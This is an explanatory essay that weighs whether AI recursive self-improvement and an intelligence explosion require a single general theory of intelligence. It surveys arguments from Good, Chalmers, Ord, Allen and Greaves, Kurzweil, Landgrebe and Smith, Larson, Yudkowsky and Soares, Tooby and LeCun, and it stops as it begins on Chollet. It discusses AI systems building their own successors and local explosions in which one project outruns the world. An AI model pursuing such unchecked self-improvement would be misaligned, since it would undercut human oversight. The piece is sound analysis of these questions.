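# Does AI self-improvement need a single general theory of intelligence?

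## What recursive self-improvement and a theory of intelligence mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Computer scientists have speculated for decades that this process could carry AI far past human ability. Some sceptics argue that it will stop well before then because nobody has a single general theory of intelligence. Such a theory would explain what makes any system capable across all kinds of problems, and would be compact enough to build from. An AI system would have no such theory to apply to its own design, they say, so it could not go on improving itself without limit.

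Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things and "a theory of intelligence" to mean at least four, so it is hard to tell whether the sceptics are right without first defining both terms.

### A loop that runs and a loop that accelerates

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

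In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out a step that Good takes quickly, from one better machine to a whole series of them. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything they can design. Since they designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it builds.

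The process itself can be much more modest than that end point. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. His usage covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, as well as systems that edit their own files and systems that build entirely new systems. It also includes loops that explode, loops that only speed research up by some multiple, and loops that soon fizzle out.

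AI companies and journalists often use "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also speaks of "full" recursive self-improvement, but its definition allows minimal human guidance. It reported in August 2026 that the industry had not got there, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Under the broad definition, though, recursive self-improvement is already happening, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, citing AI companies' own reports that AI has sped up their research. People who seem to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore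 just be using different definitions.

Recursive self-improvement can continue without accelerating. It accelerates only if each new system speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose a laboratory's first AI-assisted improvement takes twelve months, and each new system makes research 20% faster than the last one did. Each improvement is also harder to find than the one before, because researchers tend to pick the easy ones first. If each takes 20% more work than the last, the two effects cancel and every improvement takes twelve months. If each takes 40% more work, the second improvement takes fourteen months and the third more than sixteen. If each takes only 10% more work, the second takes eleven months and the eleventh about five.

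In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) models a comparison of this kind mathematically. He divides the strength of the feedback, meaning how much a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when this ratio is above one and fade when it is below one.

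A laboratory that doubled its effective research effort might halve every waiting time in the example above, but in Burtsev's basic model the extra effort would not change the ratio. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since it may only reflect many people working hard with a lot of computers. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold can also look ordinary for a while, so unremarkable progress does not rule one out.

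An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, stress the pace, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Muehlhauser (2012) stressed the result, and required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Either could happen without the other. AI might slowly surpass human ability over a century, or progress might speed up sharply and then stall. Ord lists many points where it could stall, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

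Most of the current discussion is about software. An improved AI system can return to research almost at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on explosions that come from software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets a demanding test for these explosions, requiring the loop to keep accelerating progress even if the stock of computing hardware and the number of human researchers stop growing.

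Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level AI systems design computer processors, and each doubling of speed takes them two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop it first. The designers get faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so either could explode without the other increasing.

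A local explosion is an intelligence explosion inside one project that outruns the rest of the world. An intelligence explosion does not have to be local by definition, although Good's talk of a single first machine suggests that it would be. Burtsev shows that a whole field can amplify its own progress even when no single laboratory does. Suppose two laboratories learn from each other, and each unit of progress at either one produces a further 0.6 units there and 0.6 units at the other. Each laboratory's gains would shrink by 40% every round if it were cut off, but when the two are connected, each unit produces 1.2 more, so the gains grow. Ord notes, however, that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind it, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

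### Four things people call a theory of intelligence

Someone who asks for a theory of intelligence might be asking for any of these:

- One measurable quantity, which every system has more or less of. Chalmers assumes one to get his argument going: a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system whatever.
- One mechanism or algorithm that produces intelligent behaviour wherever it occurs. An example is the conjecture that the whole of the brain's cortex runs a single learning rule.
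- A scientific explanation of how minds work. Good offered a sketch of one, his "subassembly" theory, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's account of thought as the activity of linked groups of brain cells.
- A mathematical ideal of the best possible agent. The standard example is AIXI, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe as the most intelligent agent there is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of how well an agent achieves goals across many environments.

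Recursive self-improvement and a theory of intelligence do not necessarily go together. Muscular strength is a good example because nobody finds it mysterious.

Anyone can use a barbell to measure strength and rank lifters by how much they lift, without knowing what muscle is made of.

A muscle contracts when protein filaments inside each fibre pull past one another, shortening the fibre. This is as close to a single mechanism as biology gets. It is the same in a champion weightlifter and a spectator, so knowing it doesn't let us predict which of them will lift more. That depends on how much muscle each has, where the tendons attach, how well the nerves recruit the fibres and how often the person has practised the lift.

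A full scientific explanation would cover all of that, but it would not settle whether the strongest person is the one with the best deadlift, the hardest grip or the ability to carry a piano up four flights of stairs. Someone could understand all three performances perfectly and still find no single number that underlies them.

Finally, elementary mechanics describes the ideal lifter. Raising 100 kilograms by two metres against gravity takes at least 1,960 joules of energy, and a perfect lifter would use no more than that. This limit is exact and applies to people, cranes and elephants, but it doesn't help anyone build an arm.

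The same gaps can exist in the study of intelligence. Researchers can know a system's test score without knowing what produced it, or know its learning rule without being able to explain what it can do after years of learning. They can also define the best possible agent, but they would still need a design for building it.

The definition of an intelligence explosion depends on how intelligence is measured. Ord points out that people could agree on how to rank every AI system by intelligence and still disagree about what numbers to attach to the ranking. For example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially.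 Everitt and colleagues report a similar objection from Toby Walsh, a critic of the intelligence explosion, who argues that growth that looks explosive on one measure may look ordinary on another.

This makes "speeds up" ambiguous, which may be part of why the definition Chan and colleagues use is appealing. It compares the time a set of advances takes with the time the same advances would otherwise have taken. That comparison requires a measure of time and some way to recognise the advances, but not a scale of intelligence.

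The single general theory of intelligence that matters to the sceptics is one that people could use to build an intelligent system. It is therefore closest to a mechanism or a scientific explanation. A builder can use a measure of intelligence to check whether a change has helped, but not to decide which change to try.

### The sceptical argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the argument looks like this:

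1. (No-theory premise) Nobody has a single general theory of intelligence.
2. (Necessity premise) Nobody, human or machine, can improve general intelligence repeatedly without such a theory.
3. (Access premise) AI systems could not find such a theory themselves.
4. (Conclusion) So AI systems cannot drive their own improvement without limit.

Because the necessity premise includes the word "repeatedly", a sceptic can allow occasional lucky discoveries, or even a long run of them on a narrow task. The premise rules out a sustained series of improvements to general ability.

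"Theory" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Suppose someone defends the premise that no theory exists by observing that researchers cannot agree on how to measure intelligence, and defends the premise that a theory is necessary by observing that engineers need to understand what they build. Both observations might be true, but together they would not prove the conclusion, because the first is about lacking a measure of intelligence and the second is about needing an explanation of it.

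The no-theory premise has two versions, which lead to different arguments. The weaker version is that nobody has yet found a single general theory of intelligence. An argument from this version also needs the access premise, because an AI system might find a theory that people have missed. And if people found the theory next year, they could give it to their machines, which would remove the obstacle. The weaker version therefore supports a conclusion about AI systems only for as long as the theory is missing. A sceptic who wants a stronger conclusion has to explain why people will not find it either.

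The stronger version holds that there is no such theory to find. If so, the access premise is automatically true, since no system can discover a theory that does not exist. The stronger version could be true even if a complete description of a capable system existed, because that description might be far too long and detailed to count as one compact account, or might apply only to that system. But the stronger version is a claim about what anyone could ever discover, so the lack of a theory in today's textbooks does not establish it.

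The conclusion comes in three strengths, each with its own version of the necessity premise.

The sceptic's boldest conclusion is that unlimited self-improvement is impossible. It requires the strongest form of the necessity premise, that improvement without a theory eventually stops. On Ord's broad usage the self-improvement loop is already running, so the sceptic must conclude that it will eventually stop or that it will never run without people, rather than that it will never start.

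A sceptic can instead draw the milder conclusion that self-improvement is slow. This relaxes the necessity premise: improvement without a theory is possible but laborious, and each gain takes at least as long as the last, as in the laboratory whose waits grow from twelve months to fourteen and then to sixteen. AI could still eventually pass human ability by a wide margin.

If there is no single general theory of intelligence, the most modest conclusion is that self-improvement will not be both sudden and local. On this view, progress consists of many separate discoveries, and no single project is likely to make enough of them, fast enough, to leave everyone else behind. Even if that is right, two or more laboratories that trade discoveries could set off an intelligence explosion together.

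## The argument that understanding must come first

Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves thought that people would need a science of intelligence before they could build intelligent software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an essay for MIT Technology Review, they argued against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" by about 2045, when machines would become so much more intelligent than people that nobody could foresee what came next.

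Kurzweil based his forecast on the "law of accelerating returns", his claim that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself keeps rising. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate people were used to. Allen and Greaves replied that this law is a pattern in past data and could stop holding at any time. They also argued that faster chips only run existing software faster, while the singularity would need much smarter software. They thought that writing such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that researchers had barely begun to acquire that understanding.

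This is the necessity premise, applied to building general intelligence rather than to improving it. Allen and Greaves combined it with the weaker no-theory premise, that nobody has the theory yet. They thought a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. A breakthrough in brain science would have overturned this conclusion about timing.

### Three routes to the software

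The research group AI Impacts set out the argument premise by premise in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). In outline it runs:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. They are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
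4. They are unlikely to be able to duplicate one by then.
5. They are unlikely to create an equivalent from scratch by then.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

One open route would be enough to get the software, so Allen and Greaves needed a reason against each of the three.

Understanding the brain by 2045 would require neuroscience to advance far faster, and they saw no sign of that happening. Important discoveries about the brain had come at irregular intervals that nobody could have predicted. Their examples include long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between brain cells that are active together, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself.

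Allen and Greaves argued that even duplicating a brain would require understanding how it works. They used an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also picked up: to simulate a bird in flight, someone needs to know how its parts work together as well as have a complete diagram of its anatomy. Similarly, a perfect scan of a brain would show where every cell is and what it touches, but a programmer would still have to know what each cell does when a signal arrives.

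Allen and Greaves thought that AI research was a long way from creating an equivalent from scratch and wasn't improving exponentially. The programs of the time were brittle. They did one thing well but could not draw obvious conclusions outside it.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves also had a general reason to expect slow progress, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. The brain was their main example. The closer researchers looked, the more variation they found between pieces of neural tissue, so each advance revealed more work than it finished. Allen and Greaves thought AI research would slow for the same reason.

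The complexity brake is plausible for brain science, but AI Impacts noted that the essay contains too little evidence to judge how strong it is. Allen and Greaves describe progress as slow and the remaining distance as long without measuring either, and even slow progress could cover a long distance in 34 years. Other people with at least as much expertise disagreed, so AI Impacts called the question open.

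The brake is only one side of the ratio in Burtsev's model, so even a strong brake would not necessarily stop AI systems from improving one another.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week or so in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil's more interesting point was about how much information it takes to specify a brain.

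Allen and Greaves had stressed that every structure in the brain is different. Kurzweil said that if each neural circuit had its own design, the design of the brain would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design has to fit in the genome, which is far smaller. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each with four possible values and so carrying two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or roughly 750 million bytes. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million and then removes the repetition, since one sequence alone recurs hundreds of thousands of times. That leaves 23 million bytes, which he points out is smaller than Microsoft Word.

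He has given other figures at other times, from 12 million bytes to 50 million. The differences hardly matter to his argument, because even 50 million bytes is far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. The genome must instead specify a process that builds the same sort of thing over and over. Kurzweil estimates that the cortex contains around a billion pattern-recognising units, whose wiring is also highly repetitive. Similarly, a knitting pattern can fit on one page, though the sweater has tens of thousands of stitches, because the knitter repeats most of the instructions many times.

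The biologist PZ Myers had attacked Kurzweil's use of the genome a year earlier, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). The genome works only inside a cell, in an embryo, where proteins and neighbouring cells interact in ways that no one can read off the DNA, so Myers held that development adds information that the genome does not contain. Kurzweil agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from its genome and said he had never proposed to. He was only using the genome to estimate how complicated the brain's design is. That distinction is fair, but Myers's point still weakens the estimate, because the size of the genome leaves out the other information needed to build a brain from it.

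A short design can also be very hard to understand. One example is a rule for positive whole numbers: if the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Every starting number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1 when the rule is repeated, but mathematicians have failed for decades to prove that all of them do.

So the genome argument mostly answers the claim about unique circuits, and so part of the case against copying brains. It only partly answers the complexity brake. If the brain's inborn design is finite and fairly small, scientists studying it cannot go on finding new layers forever. But the brake is about how long each layer takes, which we can't work out from the number of bytes in the genome.

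Kurzweil's defence of his law addresses the brake more directly. He compares the law with those of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he thinks that single technology projects are likewise unpredictable while the overall trend is smooth. In his account, when one approach reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, researchers find another. But his evidence is the price and capacity of computing hardware. Allen and Greaves were asking whether the understanding of cognition follows a similar curve, and improvements in hardware would not show that it does. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), which reprints long passages from both men, objects more bluntly that Kurzweil seems to infer that people will solve every hard problem because they have solved hard problems before.

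Kurzweil wanted to study the brain to speed up AI research, but he noted that much of that research had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. If he is right, brain science helps AI researchers but isn't necessary, which weakens the argument that understanding must come first.

### Copying and growing without understanding

Other critics of Allen and Greaves directly attacked the premise that understanding is necessary. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. A clerk can likewise copy a letter in a language he can't read without changing its meaning.

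Part of the bird analogy still holds, because someone copying a brain needs to know which of its features matter and how each type of cell behaves, even if they don't know how the cells together produce a thought. This can be hard to learn. When Allen and Greaves wrote, biologists had possessed a wiring diagram for the 302 neurons of a small roundworm for 25 years, and nobody could yet simulate the worm's behaviour from it. But knowledge of the parts is much less than a general theory of intelligence, and researchers can collect it one cell type at a time.

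AI developers ended up growing their systems, an approach the essay barely considers. To train a language model, they start with a network that contains billions of adjustable numbers, all set more or less at random. The network predicts the next word in a piece of text. The developers' software then calculates how a small change to each number would have improved the prediction, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process with more text. After enough rounds, the network can write essays and computer programs. Its developers wrote the rule for changing the numbers, but they don't know in any detail what the numbers have come to represent.

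Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the result as extraordinary capability without the scientific foundations of a mature discipline. In the traditional sciences, he writes, reliable technology usually comes out of theory, whereas AI has advanced mainly because people kept trying things and measured how well they performed. (AI is not the only technology that people built before they could explain it.)

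Allen and Greaves did, in a sense, list this route, because growing a system counts as creating one from scratch. But they assumed that whoever took it would have to understand what they were making. One example in their essay provides a small test of that assumption. They said that AI at the time could not infer that a tightrope walker would have an excellent sense of balance. Any leading chatbot in late 2026 can make this inference and explain it, though nobody gave it a theory of cognition first.

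Their opponents also misjudged the example of the tightrope walker, because the inference turned out to need less than either side had supposed. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* thought that Allen had tied the singularity too closely to copying human intelligence, a criticism that others shared. The economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to advance through many separate improvements, also criticized the essay at the time. But the commenter suspected that by the time a machine could work out that tightrope walkers have good balance, "Strong AI" would not be far off, and people still disagree about how far off it is.

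Allen and Greaves said that the software could not exist without the science, but much of that software now exists without it. They could still make a narrower claim, that growing systems without a theory will work only up to some level of ability. Nothing in the last fifteen years rules this out, though it needs its own evidence.

### Systems that no equation captures

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the mathematician and biochemist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible and that no future discovery will change this. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarizes their argument. To build general intelligence in software, people would have to emulate the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence, which is a complex dynamic system. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that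 would let a computer emulate them, so nobody can build general intelligence on a computer.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon (2023), who reviewed the book, lists seven features that a system must have to be complex in the full sense. Three of them give the flavour:

- It has a steady supply of energy, so it does not generally settle into equilibrium. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature and stays there, but a living brain never settles down like this.
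- The boundary between it and its surroundings keeps changing, along with the states it can be in.
- It is chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start can grow into large differences later.

Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument both to the brain and to the world in which an intelligent machine would have to act. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they argue that no model will ever fully capture natural systems such as the climate and the human brain, because these systems are fundamentally irregular and unpredictable.

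If they are right, this supports the stronger no-theory premise and, with it, the access premise. They also rely on a version of the necessity premise when they argue that building intelligence requires emulating the system that already has it.

Simon grants that complex systems are very hard to model. Scientists usually can't find exact solutions even for much simpler systems, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity. They use approximations instead, and these get harder to find as a system becomes more chaotic and changes its behaviour more over time. But Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no approximation could ever be good enough for general intelligence, not just that good ones are missing in some cases, and Simon calls that extremely ambitious. Weather forecasters can't solve the equations of the atmosphere exactly and will never predict the weather on a particular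 afternoon next year, but their forecasts for tomorrow are still useful.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) makes a related objection. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could exist. If he is right, their argument supports only the weaker no-theory premise, that nobody has the mathematics now, and not the stronger one, that nobody ever will.

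The step about emulation seems even weaker to me than the step about mathematics, because people can build a system without being able to predict what it will do. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, is chaotic. Nobody can predict where a particular one will be after a minute of vigorous swinging, but anyone with two rods and two hinges can make one. Building a system of a given kind doesn't require an accurate model of the individual case, as predicting its behavior does.

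Landgrebe and Smith could answer that software differs from rods and hinges because a program is itself mathematics. This is true, but the mathematics in a language model is a formula that training has fitted to an enormous amount of human writing. It does not describe a brain, and it can be useful without resembling whatever produced the writing.

Their predictions are easier to check than their metaphysical claims. In the University at Buffalo's August 2022 announcement, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, Smith accepted that machine learning can beat people in confined settings where rules determine everything. But he denied that it could discover the rules governing "just any activity taking place in an open environment", which he said human brains do every day. The book also has a chapter on why machines will not master human language.

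OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Conversation is about as open as an environment can be, since either speaker can change the subject, joke or lie, and by late 2026 machines handle all of this fluently. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that fluency is not mastery, or point to the word "any", because success at conversation does not prove success at everything. But they chose language as their example, and it now counts against their argument.

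Smith's concession about confined settings also matters for self-improvement, because parts of AI research resemble a game with rules. A researcher changes a training program, runs it and gets a score. If machines can outperform people at this kind of work, they could do a lot to improve AI even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about open environments.

### Guessing at explanations

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, is more specific about which theory is missing. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he uses a distinction between three kinds of inference that goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction works out what must be true if certain other things are true. Induction generalises from many cases. Abduction guesses at what would explain something. Suppose you come into the kitchen and find half a cake gone and icing on the dog's nose. You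 would guess that the dog ate the cake, even though that doesn't follow logically from what you see, and you could guess it without having seen many similar cases.

Larson argues that older AI programs used deduction and that machine learning uses induction. He says that more data or faster computers won't turn either into abduction, and that nobody has a theory of abduction from which to write a program. Because people rely on abduction constantly, he sees no path to general intelligence without such a theory. His argument supports the weaker no-theory premise, since it describes what nobody knows at present. To conclude that machines are limited, he also needs the necessity premise.

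He expected the gap to show in ordinary language. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which one is meant, so a reader has to think about why the trophy wouldn't fit. Programs once did poorly on such puzzles, but current language models routinely solve them.

A defender of Larson might say that these models only imitate abductions that people have already written down. That would be a good explanation of their success on well-known puzzles. It is harder to explain in this way how an AI system solved number 1196 in the catalogue of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had worked a lot on that problem and closely related ones, and the AI's approach was largely different from theirs. Still, guesses are easier to test in mathematics,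 where a proof either works or doesn't, than in the search for the cause of an unfamiliar disease, where feedback is much slower and less clear.

What these systems do may be abduction, or it may be induction on a larger scale than Larson imagined. Either way, nobody programmed them from a theory of abduction. Larson may still be right that no such theory exists, but he was wrong to think that machines could not make progress on these tasks without one.

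### Whether there is anything to understand

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against inferring from the success of growing AI that intelligence has no principles to find. Some people have come to doubt that such principles exist because researchers spent decades trying to understand intelligence and mostly hit dead ends, then made rapid progress once they stopped trying.

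Their first reason is historical. Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle". He was wrong, and people have often made the same mistake of assuming that something unexplained can't be explained. Many of the basic tools of neuroscience and modern psychology are only a few decades old, so failure so far is weak evidence about what scientists could learn in a thousand years.

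This is a good reply to someone who thinks intelligence is inexplicable in principle, but a weaker one to someone who expects the explanation to be long and messy. Biologists explained life without a vital principle, but their explanation involves an enormous amount of biochemistry and is not a compact theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to things that researchers already understand, such as what is wrong with blaming a misfortune on a neighbour's witchcraft. That hypothesis sounds simple and seems to explain everything. In probability theory, you compare two hypotheses by working out how probable each makes the evidence and dividing one probability by the other. A witch who might do anything makes no particular event very probable, so the evidence favours a more specific hypothesis that predicted the event. Information theory adds a precise sense in which one hypothesis is simpler than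 another. These results apply to people and machines alike, but they help more with judging an explanation than with thinking of one in reasonable time, which is the part that worried Larson.

Their other example of success is Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM's engineers programmed by hand. People can explain what any part of its code does. Deep Blue shows that people can fully understand a superhuman machine, but it only plays chess, so it doesn't show whether they can understand a general one.

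Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a large language model might have no complete short description, and that the same behaviour could arise from machinery in a thousand places inside it. They compare this with a burning log. Nobody can predict which splinter will become the first ember to drift away, but combustion is the same in every fire. An ancient philosopher who looked closely at those chaotic details and decided that fire was beyond understanding would have been wrong.

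Intelligence is like combustion only if the same process underlies it wherever it appears. Yudkowsky and Soares think the human brain is good evidence that this is so. Bees have brains specialised for hives and can't build dams. Humans could have been similar, with a separate evolved organ for every task, but roughly the same genes that let our ancestors chip handaxes also let their descendants build nuclear reactors. Evolution cannot have selected for building reactors, so it must have produced something that works across many problems.

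That is a reason to think there is something general to understand, though it doesn't show how much of human ability a theory of it would explain. People with much the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years without building a reactor, and those who eventually built one had writing, mathematics, universities, and many colleagues.

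## The argument that intelligence is not one thing

Some sceptics think nobody will ever find a single general theory of intelligence, because "intelligence" is a name for many different abilities. If they are right, the theory would have no single thing to explain, and a machine would have no single quantity to keep increasing.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view intelligence pluralism and the opposite view intelligence realism. They define the two views by three pairs of claims:

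- Realists think that one universal computational process makes any system intelligent, whether it is a dolphin or a computer. Pluralists think there are many such processes, with no common measure.
- Realists think that scientists can discover the universal process and describe it in the abstract. Pluralists think that scientists can understand each process only in the surroundings that shaped it.
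- Realists think it makes sense to rank systems by how well they approximate the universal process. Pluralists think such rankings are impossible or meaningless.

People can mix these positions. A researcher might believe in one universal process and still test each ability separately, because nobody yet has a universal test that works.

Many of the pluralists' examples come from animals. A desert ant looks for food on featureless ground and finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has gone and in which directions. The same method would do very badly in a forest, which is full of obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best everywhere. Realists reply that an ant and a hiker face the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and solve it with different approximations. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees a single problem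 here.

This dispute may never end, but it matters less than it may seem. A smartphone can navigate by satellite in the open and by counting steps and turns in a tunnel. Engineers could put both methods in the same device without first finding a single correct method of navigation.

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a problem. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. They suggest that pluralists compare systems in other ways, such as by how efficient, innovative, or dangerous to others they are.

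That concession matters because a pluralist can also compare systems by how good they are at AI research, which is the only comparison recursive self-improvement needs. So pluralism alone doesn't establish the sceptic's conclusion. The sceptic also needs a reason to think that the particular abilities used in AI research will not keep improving.

### Momentum and fitness

In the 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a more demanding kind of realism, which holds that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. Realists of this kind expect intelligence to resemble momentum more than fitness, which Ngo doubted. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists use it in short, exact laws that hold for every moving object. Fitness, roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces, is also a respectable scientific concept, but it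 depends on the organism's surroundings in so many ways that no short formula gives its value.

He thought that people with this outlook also tend to expect, for example, that there is an ideal theory of how to make decisions, and that any body of evidence supports one correct degree of confidence, even for a thinker with limited computing power. Someone can reject all of this and still believe that one AI system is smarter than another.

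Biologists can find out which of two strains of bacteria is fitter in a given dish by growing them together and seeing which one takes over. They can do this without a formula for fitness, and natural selection can keep raising fitness without one too. If intelligence is like this, the sceptic is right that there is no compact theory of it, but has not yet shown that the lack of a theory would stop AI self-improvement.

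### Bundles of specialists

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, thought that a trade-off rules out any master algorithm. He wrote in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." For instance, a program that treats every moving thing as if it wanted something would be good at predicting people but bad at predicting the weather.

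In Tooby's account, evolution got around the problem by bundling "idiot savants", programs that are each excellent in one domain, such as spatial relations, contagion or other people's emotions, and useless elsewhere. The brain has to decide which program to use when, and it doesn't always succeed. Tooby once found, halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, that his terror of falling was making it harder to get to safety.

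Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks people are specialists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports his remarks on a podcast that December. He said people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves.

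Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He used "general" to mean that a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains come close to this. He was also more impressed that people invented chess than bothered by how they play it.

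LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, whatever a brain could do in theory. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it isn't very hard to write a program that beats him.

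People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, but almost all the others are useless. One of these is memorising a random digit for every photograph that anyone could ever take. The share of all possible tasks that a mind can learn is therefore a poor guide to how many useful ones it can learn.

The chess example may even count against the sceptics. People who are bad at chess built machines that are superb at it, so a mind can make something well beyond its own abilities. An AI system would have to do much the same to improve on itself.

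LeCun and his co-authors propose that, instead of general intelligence, researchers aim for systems that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, along with useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system picks up new skills. This goal would not reassure anyone who worries about an intelligence explosion, because people can design AI systems, and a system that met the definition could learn to do it better.

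Tooby's iron law has a similar problem. He held that evolution had tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs and that people could build limitless new idiot savants. If so, AI systems could improve themselves by writing new specialists and adding them to the bundle, without a master algorithm. His argument therefore undermines the premise that improvement requires a single theory, even though it supports the premise that no such theory exists.

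Getting better at one task doesn't always make a learner worse at others. Learning to read does not make children worse at arithmetic, and it helps when the problems are in words. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a network on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks share structure and harm it when they compete for the same capacity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so more room for one skill may well leave less for another. The owners of a data centre can add capacity by buying more computers. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on gwern.net, likewise argues in reply to Kevin Kelly and other sceptics that the trade-offs that constrain evolved brains need not limit artificial ones.

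Tooby also predicted that general intelligence would not simply appear when computers had enough transistors. Since then, developers have made language models better at law, poetry, chemistry and programming largely by training similar networks with more data and computing power, without writing a separate program for each subject. Tooby's defenders could say that training creates the specialists inside the network, and some networks do send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. But the specialists would then be a by-product of one fairly simple procedure, which is not what he led his readers to expect.

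### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence is "situational". Yudkowsky quotes his essay at length and answers it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

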